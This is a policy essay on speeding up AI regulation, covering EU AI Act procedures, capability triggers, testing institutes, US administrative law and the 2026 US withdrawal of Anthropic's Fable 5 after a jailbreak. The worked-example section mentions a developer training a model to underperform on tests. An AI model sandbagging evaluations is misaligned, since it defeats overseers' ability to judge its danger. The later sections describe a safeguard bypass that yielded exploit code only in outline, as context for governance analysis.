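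But when there are only a few companies, each also has more power over the people who oversee it. A regulator that depends on five firms for information and trained staff can't easily risk falling out with them. If government departments use the firms' models every day, withdrawing one would disrupt the government as well as the company. Khan adds that an agency free to update its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party that appears before it. The usual defence is a formal procedure with public comments and written reasons, but this takes time, and delay is a bigger problem when the technology is changing quickly.

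Amodei gives historical examples of companies that captured the state or began to act like a state, including the East India Company. He worries that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either companies or governments. He runs one of the companies he is warning about, but his worry about governments deserves attention regardless.

If a state took over frontier development, it would make the decisions about training, internal use, release and disclosure that companies make now. It could keep its reasons secret on national security grounds, which are harder to challenge in court than trade-secret claims. Today the companies watch one another, and an unhappy researcher can move to a competitor. A single national project would remove both modest checks. It would also give one institution control of surveillance tools, autonomous weapons and the power to arrest people. Amodei worries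 that an automated army might carry out unlawful orders that human soldiers may refuse.

Because democratic governments answer to voters, legislatures and courts, they have a claim to make these decisions, which companies do not. That claim is weaker if one official can decide in secret. It would be safer to divide the work, so that independent evaluators report on a model, an agency decides whether to block it, and a court can overturn the agency's decision.

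The role for judges in Anthropic's leaked bill would make it harder for a government to punish a company it disliked. But the government would have to win in court before it could block a release. A law could instead let the agency block a release for 30 days on its own authority, and require it to persuade a court before extending the block. An arbitrary order would then delay a release by a month at most, and the public would not have to rely on a court to rule before the model came out.

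## Making rules and regulators faster

Governments can already change rules without passing a new law, sometimes within days or even seconds. Adaptive regulation lets officials revise rules on a schedule or when a stated event occurs. It has worked best where lawmakers decided in advance what would happen and when. Officials who only had permission to act have sometimes taken as long to do so as a legislature might take to pass a law.

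### Powers to change a law's details

The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to change some parts of the Act through "delegated acts". One of these parts is the training compute threshold for systemic risk. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, requires the Commission to update the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The procedure, in the European Commission's *Article 97*, has four steps:

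1. The Commission consults experts chosen by each member state.
2. It adopts the change and immediately notifies the European Parliament and the Council.
3. Either of them can object within three months, or extend that period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the change takes effect. It can start sooner if both confirm that they won't object.

Once the Commission decides on a change, the process takes at most about six months, compared with 39 months for the original Act. Legislators also keep a good deal of control, because the Commission holds these powers for five years at a time and either the Parliament or the Council can revoke them at any point.

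The Commission has been slow to use the power. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*) reported that it would brief member states that September on an update to the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, the Commission listed the threshold review among its priorities for the year but put aside work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note described by LexisNexis (2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). By April it still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The text of 27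 July 2026 still set the threshold at the original 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission may have had good reasons to hesitate. A higher threshold would free some companies from duties they had already prepared for and do nothing about capable models that need little training compute. But the Act specifies no event that forces a decision, and "when necessary" can justify almost any delay. Legislators could have added a deadline, as they did for another delegated power in the 2026 amendment. Under that amendment, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt rules on high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

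### Scheduled reviews

A scheduled review forces officials to look at a rule even when nobody is complaining about it. *Article 112* of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to check the Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year. The Commission must review most other parts by 2028 or 2029, and then every three or four years. The yearly review doesn't cover the chapter on general-purpose models, where the technology is changing fastest.

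The European Commission published the first yearly review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), on 20 May 2026. Officials sorted 3,791 incidents from a public database, most of them from news stories, and examined about 30% of them in more detail. They found one possible gap in the bans, for AI-generated sexual images and child abuse material, which the 2026 amendment soon covered. They thought it was too early to judge nearly everything else, because the Act's high-risk duties had not started and nobody was yet enforcing its bans.

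The review covered incidents up to 31 May 2025, almost a year before the report appeared. At METR's latest rate, AI time horizons grow about ninefold in that time. The review did little to close that gap, since the amendment passed its final vote less than a month after the report appeared and legislators must have been working on it well before then. The review also produced a list of things to watch, including financial scams and political disinformation, which could make the next review quicker.

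After a review, the Commission can add a high-risk use to the list itself if the use falls within one of eight existing areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. A new ban requires full legislation, which is slower. But a ban removes a product from the market altogether, so there is a good argument for leaving that decision to elected representatives.

Since 1977, the Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review American air-quality standards every five years, but the agency has often missed the deadline. It set a standard for lead in 1978 and did not tighten it until 2008, when a court order forced it to finish the review. The new limit was ten times stricter. The agency changed the ozone standard in 1979, 1997, 2008 and 2015, at intervals of 18, 11 and 7 years.

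The reviews still brought new medical evidence into the rules, and fine-particle pollution fell by about 42% between 2000 and 2022, though cleaner engines and the decline of coal also contributed. The deadlines mattered mostly because campaigners could sue when the agency missed them. In the EU, the Parliament, the Council or a member state could bring a similar case against the Commission, but ordinary citizens would find it very hard to do so.

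A five-year review cycle would be slow for frontier AI, even if every review happened on time. At METR's latest rate, time horizons would double almost 17 times between reviews. With yearly reviews, they would double a little over three times, which is manageable if officials use recent evidence and have the power to act on it.

### Expiry dates and missing evidence

An expiry date, or sunset clause, means that whoever wants to keep a rule has to justify it. It suits a rule that a government has made in a hurry, because the rule lapses if nobody can defend it later.

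Expiry dates can also end good rules, because they give even a single opponent a chance to block renewal. In July 2023 the US House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to renew a programme that protected chemical plants against terrorism. One senator blocked quick passage in the Senate, and the programme lapsed on 28 July, although Congress had not decided that the danger was over. The government lost its authority to inspect more than 3,000 sites.

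Drug regulation shows what can happen when the default is reversed. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted "accelerated approval" to some drugs for serious diseases based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. The company promises to run a later trial to find out whether patients live longer or better, and the drug stays on sale in the meantime.

Accelerated approval has brought patients some valuable drugs years earlier, including treatments for HIV. But companies often finish the promised trials late. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had unfinished trials, and 35 of those were past their original completion dates. Another study found that only 20 of 46 uses of cancer drugs had shown a clinical benefit in follow-up trials more than five years after accelerated approval.

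Withdrawing a drug's approval can be slow even after a trial fails. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large trial in 2019 found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023 because its maker was entitled to contest the withdrawal. Congress responded to such delays in 2022 by letting the FDA require that a follow-up trial be under way before approval, and by simplifying withdrawal.

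This is an argument for making provisional permission expire in AI regulation. If a company may release a model on condition that it reports how well its safeguards work, the permission could end after six months unless the company submits the report. This would give the company a reason to act quickly. An expiry date on a safety duty has the opposite effect, because a company that dislikes the duty benefits from delaying its renewal. The agency should therefore be able to renew such a duty at least once without waiting for a legislature.

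### Automatic triggers

A trigger ties a duty to an event that lawmakers chose in advance. Stock exchanges use triggers to halt trading when prices move too far. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell about 9% below its previous close and recovered most of its loss within minutes. The market-wide halt then in force required a fall of at least 10%, so it was not triggered.

A narrower trigger did work that day. A Chicago exchange's system automatically paused trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds when orders threatened to drive the price too far, and the price began to recover soon afterwards. Individual shares had no such protection, and some sold for a penny.

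Regulators fixed part of the problem quickly. On 10 June, five weeks after the crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved a five-minute trading pause in any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. The pause began as a six-month trial, which the Commission extended and later replaced. The exchanges could move this fast because they ran the markets themselves and wanted the change.

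The later record is mixed. Market-wide halts took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time. But on 24 August 2015 the system for individual securities produced 1,278 halts, which made some investment funds harder to value. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and suspended it within a week. Traders who expected a halt had a reason to sell first, which may have made the falls worse.

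A capability trigger would apply the same idea to test results. AI capability is harder to measure than a share price, which is public and needs no interpretation. But a developer whose model is approaching the threshold has much the same incentive as those Chinese traders, and might rush to release the model before the official test unless the duty also covers models that are already public.

### A worked example

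Suppose a legislature bars developers from offering any model that can break into a well-defended company network by itself, unless safeguards keep attackers from using it that way. The law also requires developers to contain such models during internal use. It lists the duties an agency may impose, limits how long they can last, and lets the agency decide how to test models.

The agency builds a practice network and publishes the test's rules after taking public comments. In this example, each model gets 40 attempts, and the duty applies if at least 12 succeed. Britain's AI Security Institute already uses a similar test, a 32-step attack that would take a skilled person about 20 hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

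| Day | What happens | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | The legislature sets the goal, and the agency sets the test and the line | Voters, legislators, people who comment on the test, and courts that review it |
| 0 | A model succeeds in 18 of 40 attempts | The company can check the records for faults |
| 2 | The agency tells the company and publishes a short summary | The company can ask for a repeat by another tester |
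| 5 | The company must limit access to customers it has checked, secure the model's weights and report misuse weekly | A judge can suspend the order |
| 150 | The agency publishes its case for renewal | Anyone can comment, including security researchers and rival companies |
| 180 | The duty lapses unless the agency renews it with written reasons | The legislature can repeal it, and must vote on any second renewal |

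At METR's latest rate, time horizons grow only about 3% in the five days before the duty begins, and roughly triple over the whole 180 days. By then many models may pass the test, but defenders may also have repaired the weaknesses the test relies on, so the agency could reasonably decide either way on renewal.

The number of attempts matters because chance affects the score. If the agency allowed only ten attempts and set the line at three successes, a model whose true success rate is 10% would still trigger the duty in 7% of tests, and a model that succeeds half the time would fail to trigger it in 5%. With 40 attempts and a line of 12, both errors fall below 1%, as long as the attempts are independent. A model that succeeds about 30% of the time would still trigger the duty in only about half of tests. More attempts take more computing power but not necessarily more days, since the agency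 can run them in parallel.

Under this design, most of the deliberation happens before the test result, when nobody yet knows which company will have to comply. The design could fail if the developer gives testers a weakened version of the model, or trains it to do badly on this kind of attack. It could also fail if the agency takes years to agree on the first test, or keeps using one that no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones. The law should therefore let the agency replace individual tasks without reopening the whole rule, and require developers to help testers get the best performance they can from the model.

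Triggers can also depend on adoption rather than capability. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* proposes tying policy adjustments to reports of where companies use robots and which tasks the robots take over. This kind of trigger suits job losses better because they depend more on adoption than on test scores.

### Regulatory sandboxes

To test a product under supervision in a regulatory sandbox, a company applies to the regulator and they agree on conditions, which sometimes include temporary relief from particular rules. Officials then see how the product behaves before deciding how the law should treat it.

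According to European Parliament Research, each EU country must have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the AI Act originally required. The European Commission has proposed an EU-level sandbox as well, run by its AI Office from 2028. The Commission expects sandboxes to help officials find gaps in the rules and disagreements about what they mean. That knowledge would have been most useful while the standards for high-risk systems were being written, but the sandboxes will open too late to inform most of them.

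Britain's financial regulator opened a sandbox in 2016. Economists found that companies raised about 15% more capital after joining. This is evidence that the sandbox helped the companies, but not that it made customers safer or led the regulator to write better rules.

Regulatory sandboxes suit small companies with a specific product, such as a tool that helps a clinic read scans. They are less useful for frontier models, whose developers don't much need a regulator's endorsement and can already test them in private. A company with something to hide won't apply. Officials who have spent a year helping a product succeed may also judge it less strictly.

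### Public technical bodies

A regulator can respond quickly only if it has staff who understand the technology. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £360 million in government backing. The New York Times reports that the institute's staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. In April 2026 the institute published its findings on Claude Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. It was the only non-American government body with access to the model.

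The institute took six days, much less time than any of METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, though it was testing for a particular danger rather than assessing a company's whole safety argument. It could move quickly because it already had the staff, the tests and a working relationship with the company.

But the institute has no regulatory power, and companies don't tell it how they train their models. It also keeps much of its research private, which may be sensible for instructions on making weapons but makes its work harder for the public to judge. Pay is another difficulty, since staff other than senior leaders earn at most £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to work there.

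The European Commission's new powers include evaluating AI models itself, as Stan (2026) describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But the unit that would do this had only 36 people just before the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A team that size could examine one model thoroughly but would struggle if several companies released new ones in the same month.

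In the United States, CAISI, the federal testing center housed at NIST, lacks the British institute's money and the Commission's powers. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) describes a plan to raise the center's yearly budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter pace, exceeds $28 million every four hours.

Estimates of how much funding CAISI needs vary with what people want it to do. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a minimal version would cost $26 million a year (IFP). It counted about $15 million in available funding for 2026, including a loan spread over two years. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who has sponsored a bill to establish the center in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

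To be dependable, such a body would need more than money, because a government could fund excellent tests and then withhold inconvenient results. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results (Budd, 2026). A statute could guard against this by requiring publication, with exceptions for dangerous details, and by giving CAISI's director a fixed term.

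### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets (2023)*, by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that private regulators do much of this work. The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license several private regulators, and AI companies would have to buy the services of one of them. The regulators would choose their own methods and compete for customers, but they would lose their licences if they couldn't show that their methods achieve the government's outcomes.

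The plan separates a slow public decision about goals from quicker private decisions about methods. For example, a government could set a minimum level of access to credit for consumers and leave private regulators to work out how to check a bank's lending software. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), which set out an earlier version of the plan, argued that a market of private regulators would also draw money and talent into inventing better ways to regulate. A private regulator could replace an outdated test in weeks and pay salaries that no government could match.

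One objection is that companies will choose whichever regulator is easiest on them. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products and many risky securities received top ratings. Losing a customer would hurt a regulator even more in a market with only about five frontier developers. The threat of losing its licence is meant to stop a regulator from letting standards slip.

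A government can judge private regulators by their results when harm is common enough to count. If a regulator approves lending software that wrongly rejects thousands of people, the government can see it in the data. Catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose one regulator's customers have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a careless rival's have a 2% chance. After five years, the careful regulator would have a 95% chance of a clean record and the careless one a 90% chance. The government could hardly tell them apart by results, so it would need its own experts to judge their methods.

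The way the government pays regulators also matters. *Both eyes open (2023)* uses a mathematical model in which AI companies and private regulators gradually copy the most successful strategies. Rewarding regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour worked badly in the model. Companies behaved safely when regulators watched closely, so the regulators had nothing to catch and no reward for improving their methods. The paper recommends always paying regulators unless they miss something they should have found. This requires the government to sometimes discover what they missed.

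Amodei names regulatory markets as one way to provide the outside testing he proposes. Private bodies look more promising for developing new tests and checking routine matters. The decision to block a model should stay with a public authority, because it affects people who are not customers of either the developer or its regulator.

### What American law allows

The United States could adopt most of these designs, but an agency probably couldn't create them on its own. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines what courts would probably allow if the government required companies to get approval before releasing a model.

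The first obstacle is legal authority, because under the major questions doctrine an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide an issue of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used this doctrine to reject a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. Mark and Scher are certain that the doctrine would apply to approving AI models, and they find no existing agency with suitable authority.

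*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) makes vague laws riskier. For forty years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they can still consider the agency's view. If Congress told an agency to regulate "dangerous" models without defining the word, a company could argue that its model was not dangerous, and the court would not have to defer to the agency's definition.

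Congress can avoid much of this trouble with careful wording. The Court accepted in *Loper Bright* that a statute can give an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to define a term. A law could therefore name the dangers, tell the agency to define the capability that creates each one, and list the duties that may follow. The ruling also concerns the meaning of laws rather than the quality of scientific evidence, so courts should still give an agency some leeway in setting a test-score threshold, provided it explains its choice and addresses the evidence against it.

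Procedure also takes time. Mark and Scher describe a White House review of the proposed rule lasting up to 90 days, a comment period of 30 to 60 days, and another review of up to 90 days before the final rule. Together these steps can take up to 240 days, or 360 if a complicated rule needs a 180-day comment period, not counting the time for research, drafting and answering comments. At METR's latest rate, time horizons would grow about 4.6-fold in 240 days and about tenfold in 360.

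Congress can exempt a rule from the White House review, shorten the comment period or waive it. Agencies can also skip comments under the good-cause exception, sometimes even after the emergency that prompted the rule has passed. In one case, a court accepted the exception for a 2003 rule on revoking the licences of pilots who posed a security risk, which the government issued in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. But an agency that skips comments to save two months may lose more time in court if a judge rejects its reasons.

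Under the worked example, the agency would go through this procedure less often. It would need comments when it first set the test, but not each time it applied the test to a model, because applying a rule to one company is not making a new rule. If a court treated releasing a model as speech, the government would probably need clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge, and would have to justify any refusal. The example already meets most of these requirements.

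Congress couldn't copy the EU's system of objections, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that a single chamber can't cancel an executive decision. Both chambers have to pass a resolution, and the president can veto it. Congress can get a similar result by making a power expire unless it votes to renew it, but it then risks losing a useful rule to gridlock.

Legislators who vote on technical questions also need their own advisers. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress approve each of the government's own riskiest uses of AI, with help from a new research office that has separate staff for each party. Such an office could also help legislators decide whether to renew a rule on private companies, and it would cost little compared with the harm from an uninformed vote.

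### Regulators that use AI

AI could speed up regulators as well as the companies they regulate. One promising use is sorting public comments. The UK government tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and reported that the tool found almost the same themes as officials. It later used Consult on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results.

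This could save weeks on a large consultation. But it may miss the most important comment, such as an engineer's explanation of why a proposed test won't work, so officials should still read the long technical submissions themselves.

AI also makes comments easier to write. An investigation by New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fake, including millions that the broadband industry had paid for. Those comments were submitted before ChatGPT existed. Agencies may need better ways to verify who is commenting, or they could lose the time they save on sorting.

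Drafting has gone less well. In 2025 a tool from the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, helped the US housing department review more than 1,000 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. The *Washington Post* reported that, according to an employee, the tool had misread the law several times and marked correct wording as a mistake. Staff at the FDA told CNN that Elsa, the agency's AI assistant, had cited studies that didn't exist.

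In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini write first drafts of rules, in some cases within about 20 minutes. The department's top lawyer wanted rules that were "good enough". Newer models make fewer mistakes, but someone still has to check a draft against the statute and the evidence. A court could throw out the whole rule over an invented study, which would waste far more time than the tool had saved.

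Checking compliance may be the best use of AI for regulators, because agencies can often inspect only a small share of the places they regulate. Researchers at Stanford University trained a model to detect large poultry farms in satellite images of North Carolina, and with it they found about 15% more farms than an earlier count by hand. A regulator of AI companies could use similar methods to compare companies' incident reports with their safety frameworks, or to check whether a report leaves out something that earlier ones included. A person should confirm any violation before the agency acts on it, and the agency should avoid relying on a model from the company it is inspecting.

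These tools can shorten the time officials spend reading, sorting, drafting and looking for violations, but they can't make 27 governments agree on how much risk to accept or decide whether a safer model is worth a higher price. A drafting tool would save the Commission little time in raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, for example, because only one digit in the text would change.

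## How the US government acted quickly without a new law in 2026

The US government can act on a frontier model within days when it skips the steps that usually take months or years. On 12 June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models three days after their release, although Congress had passed no law on frontier AI and no agency had written a rule. At METR's latest rate, time horizons (the length of tasks AI can complete) grow only about 2% in three days. But the government published neither its criteria nor its reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether it stopped a serious danger or overreacted to a minor one.

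### From Mythos to a secret framework

Officials became concerned in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A draft executive order from May would have let developers give the government access to such models up to 90 days before other outsiders. President Trump postponed the signing ceremony because he worried that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). He signed an order less than two weeks later, on 2 June, and Tech Policy Press notes that the final text cut the 90 days to 30.

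The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack and to design, with developers, a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as covered. The order counts the 30 days of early access back from a model's release to "other trusted partners", a group it doesn't define, although news reports usually describe the 30 days as coming before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order also sets no limit on how long those partners can have a model to themselves.

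Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations doing defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

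At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day, 19 days after the order.

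The government treated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 similarly, but less strictly. At the government's request, OpenAI released the model on 26 June to only about 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, ran more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

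The agencies finished the access framework by their deadline at the start of August, but the White House refused to publish it. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," an official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. On 30 October the government told the group that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the records include a seven-page framework dated 31 July. The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's suggestion in August that it was unclassified.

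Some of the framework's contents have leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. During the 30-day review, a developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Open-weight models, which a government would find hardest to withdraw later, are exempt, though Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told companies they were considering including them.

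### The legal basis

| Step | Legal basis | Could the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | The president's authority over federal agencies | Yes, because it put no duty on companies |
| 12 June letter | The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations | No, because breaking export controls can bring heavy penalties |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | A government request | Yes, on paper |
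| August framework | The June executive order | Yes, on paper |

A president can tell agencies what to do but can't impose new duties on private companies without a statute. The June order cites no statute as authority for the reviews, and that part of the order says it doesn't authorise a mandatory licence. Just Security argues that courts would have quickly blocked a compulsory version.

The letter of 12 June was different because it used an existing law. Export controls normally apply to published lists of goods, technologies and buyers. But the Commerce Department can also send a company a confidential "is informed" letter requiring it to get a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect immediately, without a public comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has used such letters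 fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never nearly so broadly.

Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the letter fits poorly with the two rules it cites. One rule concerns exports for military intelligence in a set of countries that includes Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country, including US allies, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The other, the 2018 Act's section on interim controls for emerging technology, fits better but applies only if using the model counts as an export.

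It is doubtful that US export rules cover foreigners' use of Fable. Under those rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But Fable users receive answers to their questions without seeing the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could argue that a foreign company might collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model. Harvard Law Review counters that the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the runnable version of ordinary software as this kind of export, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

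*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents the legal case as somewhat stronger. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might cover a model's answers if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. That argument justifies controls on dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't keep those answers from users. Rozenshtein adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because the controls had not traditionally covered it.

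### Why critics call it licensing

The White House denies that it has created a licensing system, in which a company needs permission before it can sell its product. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a "green light". An official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models.

That is a fair description of the law, but critics judge the system by what happens to a company that refuses a government request. The administration says it first asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and issued the export order after Anthropic refused. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted a limited release, though it said this was not how it preferred to launch models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the order against Anthropic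 an implicit threat to every future frontier model. The journalist Timothy Lee similarly argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) that until GPT-5.6, the government might have been singling out Anthropic.

The evidence that OpenAI gave in to a threat is circumstantial. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, starting before the letter to Anthropic, and had already thought it might need to stagger the release. Two cases are also little evidence of a system. Still, a company planning a launch that autumn would have been unwise to treat a government request as optional.

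This can be worse for the company than a formal licence, because an applicant for a licence usually knows what to submit, which standard to meet and how to challenge a refusal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* supports government power over dangerous models but calls this arrangement the worst version of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after release, when customers already depended on the product.

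### Whether the danger was real

The government's best defence is that a known weakness in a powerful hacking tool can't wait for Congress. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards, enabling a cyberweapon, and that export controls were a reluctant last resort. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes officials who say the company dismissed their first warnings. In that account, Amazon and five other companies had found a way to access the model's full hacking ability. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

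Anthropic also disputes how serious the weakness was. It reports that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tested could write the same demonstration code. One of them was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that an order to Anthropic couldn't affect. If these results are right, the ban did little to keep the reported ability from foreign attackers, and it took a useful tool away from the security teams using Mythos 5. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play down the problem, but its claim is specific enough for the government to check and answer in public.

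Officials also gave different accounts of what the ban was for. Sacks said Anthropic needed to fix a weakness, and on that account the ban would be unnecessary once a fix worked. Another official, whom Transformer quotes from Axios, said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. A delay for that purpose could be valuable even if the jailbreak was minor, but it would end when government networks were ready, whatever Anthropic did to Fable. Because the government didn't publish its reasons, outsiders couldn't tell which condition it was applying or whether it had met its aim by 30 June.

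The government did get results. Anthropic fixed the reported weakness. On the day the controls ended, it also promised officials earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research. A Commerce Department spokesman told Fortune (2026) in June that two weeks of work had kept America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security". Some critics accept part of this defence, including the Center for American Progress, which says the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

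Earlier access might not have prevented the problem. Anthropic says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, but Amazon's researchers found the weakness only afterwards. A 30-day review can find some faults, but a government also needs a way to act on those that appear once a model is widely used.

### The missing rules

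If the definition is vague and the test is secret, developers can't find out in advance whether the framework will cover a model. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some technical details should stay classified but cites export controls on encryption as a precedent. The government published the key length at which controls began, so companies knew their obligations, but kept its assessment methods secret. The government could similarly publish which hacking abilities in an AI model trigger a review.

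Anthropic has suggested criteria for judging jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others:

1. How much more can an attacker do with the jailbroken model than with tools that are already available?
2. For how many different kinds of attack does the technique work?
3. How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
4. How easily can someone find or learn the technique?

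If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique scores low on the first criterion. Officials might score it higher on the second, if it did unlock the model's full hacking ability. A shared scale would show where the two sides disagree, though it wouldn't settle the dispute. Companies shouldn't set the scale alone, because they lose money when a finding counts as severe.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon since February over being designated a "supply chain risk", and the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export order. That doesn't prove the order was a punishment, and the later limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that officials had wider concerns about hacking. But the government gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI only a request. With a published standard, outsiders could judge whether this difference was due to the models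 or to the companies' relations with the government.

The choice of trusted partners raises the same problem on a larger scale. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with early access in August and found no published criteria for joining. A bank that gets a strong hacking model early can repair its systems before attackers have similar tools, while a competitor outside the group can't. Smaller AI developers were also unhappy because, as Fortune (2026) reported in August, much of the industry couldn't see the thresholds or the list of partners. Leading companies may mind less. Just Security argues that firms confident of their access to the White House can gain more from influencing how officials use their discretion than from comprehensive regulation.

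A company that thinks officials have made a mistake has few ways to challenge them. By its own terms, the June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. The 2018 export-control law exempts decisions under it from the usual rules on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger has to rely on narrower claims, such as that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion Legaltech sued over the Fable order on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later. Courts rarely decide a difficult question of law that quickly, so an order that lasts a few weeks can have most of its effect before a judge rules on it.

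### Emergency laws as a comparison

Congress can also move fast. President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance powers, on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the 11 September attacks. The CARES Act, a pandemic relief law worth about $2 trillion, took effect on 27 March 2020, two weeks after President Trump declared a national emergency. Both laws had serious faults, but they also had large majorities, published texts and recorded votes, which the 2026 measures lacked.

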